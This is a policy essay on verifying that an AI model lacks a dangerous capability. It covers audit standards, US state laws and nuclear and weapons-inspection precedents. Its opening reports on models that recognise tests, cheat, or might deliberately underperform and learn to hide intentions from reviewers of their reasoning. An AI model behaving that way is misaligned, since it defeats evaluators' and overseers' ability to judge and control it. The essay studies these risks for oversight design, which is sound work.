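There is weaker evidence that a model has deliberately failed a real evaluation than that one has recognised it was being tested. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Such a review is useful only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the reasoning, since a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its intentions. Developer B could offer its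 training records as evidence that it followed the same policy, but saying that it never broke the policy is another completeness claim.

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the trials together can reveal. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and hiding its ability in every trial. A million clean trials could then reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of five. If the chance that it was dangerous was 10% beforehand, it would still be about 2.2% afterwards.

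Nobody knows the true figure for B's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says this leaves an unmeasurable error in every statement about what the system can do. The safety case it discusses therefore relies on safeguards that work however capable the model is. B could use such safeguards to reduce the danger, but they wouldn't show that the model lacks the forbidden capability.

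A better-behaved model may be harder to judge. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether it has, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

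### Who should write the protocol

Developers now write many of the rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine companies commit to when or how often they will test, and seven state that they intend to bring out the model's full capabilities. All 12 provide for updating their policies, which is necessary but also lets a company change the rules it is supposed to follow.

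Developer B would be tempted to write a test that almost any model fails, while State A would be tempted to write one that any competent biology model passes. A joint technical body could write the protocol instead, with biologists and experienced testers appointed by both sides. It would have to keep the task pool secret, because developers could train on the tasks and because some of them would be useful to someone who wanted a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details of this kind to an independent third party, which would vouch for them in the public report.

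The body would also need the right to report what it found. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The European code limits developers' control over findings when independent evaluators test models already on the market. A developer may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk.

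Models will outgrow even a good protocol. METR's tasks could no longer measure Sol reliably if cheating counted as success, and a biology exam becomes useless once every new model passes it. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. That seems too slow for test methods. Under a two-year cycle, testers using ARC-AGI-3 might have kept the old settings long after OpenAI had shown that those settings lowered the scores.

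The chapter partly avoids this by making test results go out of date. A developer must update its report if new developments seriously undermine its earlier tests or improve the available methods. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Drafters of a red-line agreement could put the list of required items in the treaty and the tasks and methods in a numbered annex, which the technical body could revise several times a year. B would have to pass the version of the test in force when it committed to its weights, then take the test again after a major revision. If it failed the new version, the old result would still prove that it had followed the rules at the time.

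The annex would also need an outcome other than pass or fail for cases like Sol's, where the testers follow the rules but do not trust the result. The drafters would then have to decide whether B may keep using its model while the testers prepare harder tasks.

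## What does "reasonable assurance" require?

State A will probably never see most of Developer B's training records and test results, because B has no reason to show them to a rival. An independent auditor could examine them confidentially and publish an opinion. Auditors use the term *reasonable assurance* for a high but not absolute level of confidence in a stated claim, and drafters of AI laws have adopted the term. How useful this assurance is to State A depends on which claim the auditor examined.

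### The parts of an engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a standard for claims other than company accounts, such as a company's statement that it complied with a law. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the auditor's job, called an *engagement*, has four main parts:

- **A claim:** B states something that the auditor can check, such as "we ran every test in the protocol on this model".
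- **Criteria:** These are the benchmarks for judging the claim, in this case the protocol. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify.
- **Evidence:** Before she accepts the work, the auditor must expect to get the evidence that her conclusion will need.
- **An independent practitioner:** The auditor can be neither B, which makes the claim, nor State A, which will use the report. She may consult biologists, but she alone is responsible for the conclusion.

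The standard counts an omission as a misstatement. If B's list of training data leaves out a manual on pathogens, the auditor should treat the list as wrong even if every entry is accurate. So she has to examine B's claims of completeness as well as its records. She must also ask B to confirm in writing that it has given her all the relevant information it knows of. This confirmation is useful if B later turns out to have lied, but it comes from the company under suspicion.

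### What the auditor may conclude

ISAE 3000 recognises two levels of assurance, and each has its own form of conclusion.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the auditor accepts a materially wrong claim | Acceptably low in the circumstances | Higher, but still acceptable in the circumstances |
| Typical work | More checking of individual items and of the company's own controls | More reliance on questions to staff and on comparisons of figures |
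| Form of conclusion | Positive: in the auditor's opinion, B's statement is correct in all material respects | Negative: nothing has come to the auditor's attention that makes her believe B's statement is materially wrong |

The negative form is much weaker than it may sound, because an auditor who has looked at very little can truthfully report that she noticed nothing. ISAE 3000 requires her to describe her work and to warn readers that a limited assurance engagement provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement.

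If the auditor can't get enough evidence, she may give a *qualified* conclusion, which accepts the claim "except for" some part of it. She may also issue a *disclaimer*, which expresses no conclusion, or withdraw. If the claim is materially wrong throughout, she gives an *adverse* conclusion. She may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because she lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance. So B couldn't ask for reasonable assurance, fail to support it, and then settle for a statement that nothing had come to the auditor's attention.

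The standard sets no percentage for "acceptably low". It explains that reasonable assurance falls short of certainty partly because auditors test only a selection of items and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors of company accounts have a simple model of how a wrong claim gets past them. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives it as a formula:

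audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a claim would be materially wrong if the company had no checks of its own. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or correct the error. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The auditor can only estimate the first two. Under the American auditing rules reproduced in Justia (2010), she bases her estimate of inherent risk on the company and its accounts, and her estimate of control risk partly on tests of the company's checks. She then does enough work of her own to bring the overall risk down to her target.

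Suppose that B claims its log of test runs is accurate. The auditor puts inherent risk at 0.5 and control risk at 0.4, and she wants an audit risk of no more than 0.05. Then

detection risk ≤ 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25

She can accept a one-in-four chance of missing a materially wrong log, because she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the log is still wrong when it reaches her. If "materially wrong" means that at least 1% of the entries are false, and she can recognise a false entry, she needs to check a random sample of 138 entries and find no errors. The table shows how the required sample size changes with her estimates.

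| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest permitted detection risk | Clean entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 207 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 299 |

In the last row, the auditor gives B no credit and needs 299 clean entries, the same as the number of clean trials needed to bound a model's success rate at 1%. In the first row, she trusts B's controls so much that she doesn't need to check any entries under the formula. An auditor who is too generous about B's controls can therefore justify skipping most of her work.

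The 5% target is the share of all logs that are wrong and still get a favourable opinion, which is easy to confuse with the share of favourable opinions that are wrong. Under the original estimates, 200 of every 1,000 logs would be wrong when they reached the auditor, and she would miss 50 of them. If she also accepted all 800 accurate logs, 50 of her 850 favourable opinions, or 5.9%, would be wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 logs were wrong instead, an auditor who met the same 5% target would still miss 50, but accepting all 200 accurate logs would bring her to only 250 favourable opinions, and 20% of them would be wrong.

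### Why nobody can fill in the formula for a dangerous capability

Now suppose B claims instead that its model cannot give anyone substantial help in making a biological weapon. Inherent risk becomes the chance that a model like B's would have this ability without any precautions. Financial auditors can draw on many earlier audits in which errors eventually came to light, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI models known for certain to have or lack this ability.

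Control risk here is the chance that B's filters and internal tests fail to remove or reveal the ability. Nobody has measured how well filters work on a model as large as B's. ISAE 3000 notes that control risk may be a less useful concept for claims about a physical condition than for claims about a company's performance. A model's capability is more like a physical condition, because the model either has it or doesn't, whatever B's paperwork shows.

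To estimate detection risk, the auditor would have to try her tests on models known to have the ability, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such trials. *AS 2315*, an auditing standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, separates *sampling risk*, which comes from checking only some of the items, from *nonsampling risk*, which covers all other sources of uncertainty. Using more prompts would reduce sampling risk, but it would not correct the error if the auditor uses a poor harness or the model hides its ability.

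Multiplying the three risks also works only if detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses an error that B's controls have already missed. If she repeats B's tests with B's tools, whatever hid the ability from B will probably hide it from her. In the extreme case, detection risk is 1 and the audit risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, four times her target.

Missing figures do not by themselves rule out an audit. ISAE 3000 treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, so auditors in other fields also work without exact numbers. But those auditors have had more opportunity to learn from their mistakes. An auditor who wrongly clears B's model might not discover the mistake until somebody has used the model in an attack.

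### Assurance about the process and assurance about the model

The auditor could give B reasonable assurance on a well-drafted claim about its process. For example, B might claim that between two dates it ran every test in version 3 of the protocol on weights with a certain hash, and reported every run. The auditor would use the protocol as her criteria, and the logs, the hash and the testers' own copies of the results as evidence. She would still have to look for unreported runs, which she can do by comparing the logs with the computing time B used.

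An auditor has no suitable criteria for judging the claim that the model lacks the forbidden capability unless the agreement sets a numerical threshold for uplift. Even then, she would need evidence that nobody could elicit more capability from the model than the testers did. Without that evidence, she should refuse the engagement or disclaim a conclusion.

B might suggest limited assurance from the start, which would avoid the rule against switching later. The auditor could then report that nothing had come to her attention to suggest that the model has the capability. However, ISAE 3000 says that the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the higher the level of assurance must be to be meaningful to users, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. The risk of a biological weapon is presumably such a case.

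ISAE 3000 also allows an engagement on one part of a subject if that part has suitable criteria, so the auditor could examine B's testing without giving an opinion on the capability. But under the standard, she should consider whether the part meets users' needs, and whether the company has left out more significant parts with worse results. If B asked for an audit of its chatbot but not of a specialised biology model, she should be suspicious.

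The two sides may not need an opinion. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, which falls outside ISAE 3000, the auditor performs checks the parties have chosen and reports what she finds without drawing a conclusion. She might report that she recomputed 300 hashes and 299 matched. State A could then judge the facts for itself, and nobody could present her report as a certificate of safety.

### How California's wording changed

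California legislators tried to write a similar standard into law with SB 1047, a bill Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform about as well. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

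A later version required "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability. Critics, many of them in the technology industry, said the bill was impossible to comply with, because no developer can prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for its model. Supporters replied that critics had misread the standard, since neither "reasonably exclude" nor "reasonable assurance" means certainty.

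The supporters were right about the wording, and other provisions made the March version less severe than the criticism implied. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it adopted safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. A developer that made the determination in good faith but was wrong still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied again.

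But the critics had a good point about the evidence. The March version counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The developer had to make its first determination before training, when there was no model to test, and certify it under penalty of perjury. Requiring only "reasonable" assurance lowers the confidence a developer needs, but the developer still needs evidence. An auditor who cannot get evidence for a claim must decline to give an opinion, whatever the level of assurance.

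SB 1047 also used "reasonable assurance" differently than auditors do. Under ISAE 3000, an independent practitioner obtains assurance about somebody else's claim, whereas under the bill, the developer had to provide assurance about its own model.

In August 2024, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, so the new wording was meant to put the focus on testing and reducing risks. Reasonable care, the most common standard in American liability law, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The amended bill listed factors for judging it, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and risk investigation.

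| Wording | What the developer has to justify | What follows if a careful developer's model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | A conclusion that the model has no hazardous capability and is not close to having one | The conclusion was wrong, though the developer may be excused for a good-faith error |
| "Reasonable assurance" | High confidence that the model has no hazardous capability | The developer must show that its evidence justified the confidence |
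| "Reasonable care" | Its own precautions | The developer may have complied fully |

The bill's final wording came close to imposing an obligation of conduct, so a court would have examined the developer's precautions rather than the limits of its model.

Calvin describes other changes in the same direction. Developers had to specify their tests before deployment rather than before training, and they no longer certified anything under penalty of perjury. They faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. But the rules for auditors became stricter. A state agency would write binding regulations for them, and the Attorney General could seek penalties against any auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to decide what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

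### What Illinois will ask of auditors

Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits without requiring anyone to show that a capability is absent. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is called, applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor's report must include:

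- whether the developer has *substantially complied* with the requirements
- any *material deviations*, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's *internal controls*, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the power to secure it
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

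Auditors ordinarily check things like these. If B's framework requires a biology test before release, the auditor can compare the dates of the test and the release. If it requires a senior employee to approve the release, she can ask who approved it and whether that person could have refused.

The law does not specify a level of assurance. It requires auditors to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so one auditor could give reasonable assurance and another only limited assurance. It also does not define "substantially complied". Readers will have to study the report's methods section to learn how much assurance the audit provides, and the developer may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The state may request the report, but that copy is also subject to redactions. SB 1047, by contrast, would have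 given California's Attorney General access to unredacted material.

A more serious limitation for State A is that developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own frameworks. Suppose that B sets a threshold for help with biological weapons, finds that its model exceeds it, and adds the safeguards that its framework prescribes. An Illinois auditor could rightly find that B had complied. Under an agreement that banned the capability, the same audit report would be evidence of a breach.

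Skipping the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by the rule. Under the Act, a favourable audit gives a developer no special protection in court, whereas certification under California's proposed SB 813 would.

### Other American rules

California and New York have similar laws but no such audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar apart from the audit. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In California and New York, the public depends mainly on the developers' own accounts of whether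 they comply.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor does not break the law.

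| Rule | What the developer must do | Outside audit | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes, under state regulations for auditors | Would have been |
| SB 53, California | Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| SB 315, Illinois | Publish a framework and comply with it | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes |
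| White House accord | Maintain internal controls and board oversight | Yes | No |

No law enacted so far requires a developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as part of a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. That fairly describes who does the checking, but the auditor will still check the developer's conduct.

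### Whether the auditors exist

An obvious objection is that there are too few qualified auditors and they lack adequate methods. People who want such audits largely agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid growth in the number of auditors, without a loss of quality, among the most urgent challenges. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test AI systems or other products.

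Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation.

| Level | Position in the proposal |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI |
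| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more access to private information and less reliance on their statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, and the level at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company |

These levels, like limited and reasonable assurance, indicate how much confidence to place in a conclusion, but the two scales do not correspond. State A would want AAL-4 because it has accused B of hiding something. An audit at AAL-1 would suit a regulator who trusts B's honesty but wants a second opinion on its work. Even AAL-4 would rule out deception but not an honest mistake about what the model can do.

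The objection is therefore much stronger against audits of capabilities than against the audits that Illinois requires. Auditors already know how to check dates, approvals and internal controls, and a firm that lacks expertise in AI can hire experts. The Illinois rule also covers only developers with very large models and very large revenues, so a few competent audit firms might be enough. Auditors for an international agreement would be harder to find, because rival states would all have to trust them.

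More auditors won't help much if developers can choose the most lenient ones. Illinois forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

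Annual audits may also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. ISAE 3000 does not require an auditor to do further work after the date of her report. Brundage and colleagues would have each report list conditions and would treat its findings as out of date once those conditions no longer hold. B's auditor could tie her opinion to the hash of the tested weights and a list of permitted tools, so that B would need a new review as soon as it fine-tuned the model or connected it to a laboratory database.

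## Have weapons inspectors accepted records as proof of absence?

An auditor's favourable opinion might not satisfy a rival state, but weapons inspectors have persuaded governments before. In the early 1990s, South Africa and Iraq both claimed to have given up weapons they had once made, and both had destroyed evidence before inspectors could see it. Inspectors largely accepted South Africa's account within two years, but after twelve years they still couldn't confirm Iraq's, even though Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles.

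### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

Uranium lends itself to this because an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys it. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the kind that weapons need. The plant separates this *feed* into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called *tails*. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, sets out the *material balance*, which requires that whatever went in must also have come out:

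F = H + L + T

x_F F = x_H H + x_L L + x_T T

Here F is the weight of the feed, H of the highly enriched uranium, L of the low-enriched uranium and T of the tails. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The first equation balances total uranium, and the second balances uranium-235.

South Africa made its weapons material in a pilot plant that left about 370,643 kg of tails, containing 0.456% uranium-235 on average. The plant had therefore removed about 945 kg of uranium-235, equal to about 0.255% of the tails' weight. After allowing for starting up the plant and making reactor fuel, Cochran estimates that about 758 kg should have been in the highly enriched uranium available for weapons. He infers from a South African official's public statement that the stock was 88 to 105 kg short of the calculated amount, enough for about two bombs.

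This sounds alarming, but the calculation was too imprecise to show that anything was missing. The plant's managers thought the tails were worth little and never measured them accurately. The standard error of the 0.456% figure was 0.071 percentage points, so the margin at two standard errors was

2 × 0.00071 × 370,643 ≈ 526 kg.

The shortfall was well within this margin, but a hidden stock of 500 kg would have been too. That would have been enough for about nine weapons, on Cochran's assumption that each used up to 60 kg of 90%-enriched uranium. The balance therefore could not rule out a hidden stock large enough for weapons, just as a capability test with too few trials cannot rule out a capability.

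The IAEA needed other evidence and was lucky to get it, because many of the plants' records went back to the mid-1970s, although the inspection agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years. South Africa first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and obtained its accounts, electricity consumption since 1980 and data on imported material. They also analysed samples of the uranium and visited every site they asked to see. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the operating records were consistent with one another and with the declared production. The IAEA found apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both the pilot plant and a larger one, but "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

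That wording describes the result of a search, and the inspectors had missed a good deal. South Africa had not yet admitted that it had built six nuclear weapons. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of a nuclear test. No test had taken place there, but South Africa had dug two shafts for testing. It had dismantled the weapons and returned their uranium to civilian control ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, so the inventory could be complete while South Africa kept the weapons programme secret.

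President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents. Inspectors then compared the surviving records of weapons uranium sent out with records of uranium returned. They also examined thousands of pages on the pilot plant, including technical reports on the chemical losses that reduced its output. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work greatly reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed into the plant, and that the plant could not have made significantly more weapons material than South Africa had declared.

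The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unexplained, but the inspectors gave it lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme. Cochran wrote in 1994 that only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium-235 was in the tails or hidden elsewhere, and that measuring the tails better might increase the amount unaccounted for. The IAEA had seen far more of the evidence than Cochran, so its conclusion deserves more weight. But South Africa kept the size of its stock secret, and outsiders could not check the agency's calculations.

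### Iraq's missing records

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its forbidden weapons and let inspectors verify the declarations. In November 2002, resolution 1441 demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation from Iraq. Iraq had to hand over any forbidden weapons it still had or provide evidence that it had none left.

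Iraq said that it had destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, but it had few documents to prove it. Hans Blix headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its missiles. In January 2003, he told the Security Council what was still missing (Blix, 2003, *An Update on Inspection*).

Iraq said it had destroyed all 8,500 litres of anthrax it had declared, but it had no convincing evidence of this. It had also declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, while an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq itself had given UNMOVIC the document, so providing a genuine record had made its position worse.

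Blix separated cooperation on *process*, such as opening doors, from cooperation on *substance*, such as explaining what had happened to the anthrax. Iraq was doing fairly well on process. On substance, its declaration of some 12,000 pages mostly reprinted earlier documents and did not appear to resolve any of the open questions. It also omitted a table showing the import of 650 kg of material for growing bacteria. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because the pages had been renumbered.

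Iraqi officials argued that they deserved the benefit of the doubt if nobody could show that they had weapons. Blix answered that UNMOVIC presumed neither guilt nor innocence and that "presumptions do not solve the problem."

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that inspectors had made more than 400 unannounced visits to over 300 sites. They had found a small number of empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction, and their samples so far agreed with Iraq's declarations. But the searches could not settle what had happened in 1991. Iraq suggested testing the ground where it said it had poured away anthrax and ingredients for the nerve agent VX, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could work out the quantities so many years later.

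Iraq also gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had helped destroy its chemical weapons, which Blix welcomed because inspectors could interview them. By March, Iraq was digging up a site where it had destroyed weapons. The United States and its allies invaded that month, before the inspectors could finish.

In June, Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Blix’s Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003) quotes his warning against concluding that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for".

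The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining stocks of biological agent in 1991 and 1992, but the group lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. It could search Iraq freely and question captured officials, but this did not fully make up for the missing records.

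Iraq's history of concealment gave the Security Council reason to be suspicious. But Iraq would have lacked proof of destruction whether it had hidden its anthrax or destroyed it without keeping records, so inspectors could infer little from the missing documents about which it had done.

Obstruction was also weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it appeared, because Saddam Hussein may have been protecting himself. He feared coups and assassination, and the security services that guarded him had also helped conceal the weapons, so inspectors who investigated the concealment could learn about his guards, communications and movements. This fear had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the earlier inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. In January 2003, Iraqi officials again accused inspectors of asking questions for intelligence purposes, which Blix denied.

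This argument explains why Iraq would keep inspectors out of palaces and restrict interviews even if it had no weapons left. It explains the missing table of imports less well. A second explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. Under either explanation, a government without the forbidden weapons had reasons to behave like one that was hiding them.

### Which conditions hold for AI training

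The two cases differed in more than the honesty of the governments, since South Africa had also kept its weapons secret until 1993.

| Condition | South Africa | Iraq | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records made at the time | Plant records from the mid-1970s onwards | Few records of the destruction in 1991 | Plausible for large training runs, less so for small ones |
| Something to measure | Uranium in storage and in the tails | Material poured into the ground years earlier | Chips and their time, but not copies of a model |
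| Cooperation | Access to sites, records and staff | Access to sites, but little new evidence | Limited by secrets that developers still need |
| Agreement on acceptable doubt | The IAEA accepted the remaining uncertainty about the weapons uranium | Governments disagreed about what the gaps meant | No agreed level |

Developer B could probably meet the first condition for its largest models, because it needs detailed logs to manage expensive training runs. But South Africa's plant managers measured what was valuable to them and neglected the tails, which accounted for most of the uncertainty. B may likewise keep poor records of brief fine-tuning runs. An agreement would therefore have to list the records B must keep, including those for small runs.

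Keeping every record may also be dangerous. The IAEA's inspectors advised South Africa to keep its remaining weapons records for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroy them. Similarly, B's checkpoints help prove how B trained its model, but a thief could use one to build a weapon.

Inspectors can learn less from measuring AI training than from measuring uranium. Compute accounting resembles a material balance, since chip time spent on one job isn't available for another. But inspectors who have accounted for all the uranium know that none is left over for a bomb, while those who account for all of B's chip time still have to judge what the resulting models can do.

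Uranium accounting has a milder version of this problem, because better bomb designs need less material. Cochran estimates that South Africa could eventually have made about 50 *implosion* weapons, which compress the uranium, from material that would make only 12 of the simpler kind it built. That is about four times as many weapons, whereas fine-tuning needs only a minute fraction of the original computation to restore knowledge that B filtered out.

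Models are also easy to copy. If South Africa had moved 50 kg of highly enriched uranium to a secret store, its declared stock would have been 50 kg smaller. B can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the original. The IAEA and South Africa agreed to treat the shafts at Vastrap as useless once repairing them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. B cannot easily meet that standard by deleting a model, because anyone with a surviving copy could restore it with almost no effort. B would be in Iraq's position, able to give a truthful account of the deletion but with nothing left for inspectors to examine.

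Cooperation was easier for South Africa than it would be for B, because South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. Even so, it withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. B would have to open a working programme to inspectors. It wants to go on building models and to keep its methods from competitors, and its home state may use the same data centres for military work.

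### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) argues that this conflict between transparency and security could defeat an AI agreement even if the monitoring technology works. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it.

Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to verify compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses. The risk is greatest when the same facility is used for both permitted and forbidden work. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an AI data centre also has many uses. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and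 which data centres its military uses.

Narrower reports would reveal less, but AI can help analysts get more out of them. State A could combine B's reports of chip use with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to estimate when B will finish its next model. It could also store the reports until it has better tools to analyse them. Daley describes how this leads to a vicious circle:

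1. B's home state fears espionage and limits access.
2. State A has less information and becomes less certain that B is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in State A use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes B's home state more afraid of espionage.

Better monitoring may therefore reduce the chance of an agreement. Harack and colleagues also discuss the tension between transparency and security, but are more optimistic about the technology. They think states cannot yet verify that data centres follow rules about computing, but could after five years of serious effort, even if the data centres also do secret work. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent is a state. Both could be right, because a government might doubt that a system reveals little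 enough even if it reveals very little.

Daley also argues that instruments cannot determine how much verification is adequate. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

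Opponents of a full ban could also point to a real way of cheating, which was to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and avoid leaving other evidence. Daley expects similar disputes about AI, with some critics finding real weaknesses and others citing any conceivable method of evasion as a reason to reject the whole agreement.

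Technical evidence still limits which positions are reasonable. An engineer could show State A that accounting for 95% of State B's chip time would soon be too little to rule out a forbidden training run. But she couldn't tell State A how much risk of a secret run it should accept.

Daley recommends that states test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. The tests would measure how much cheating a system detects and how much it reveals about permitted work. Independent experts would also examine claims about evasion and publish their conclusions, but not instructions for evading detection. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system for a comprehensive test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

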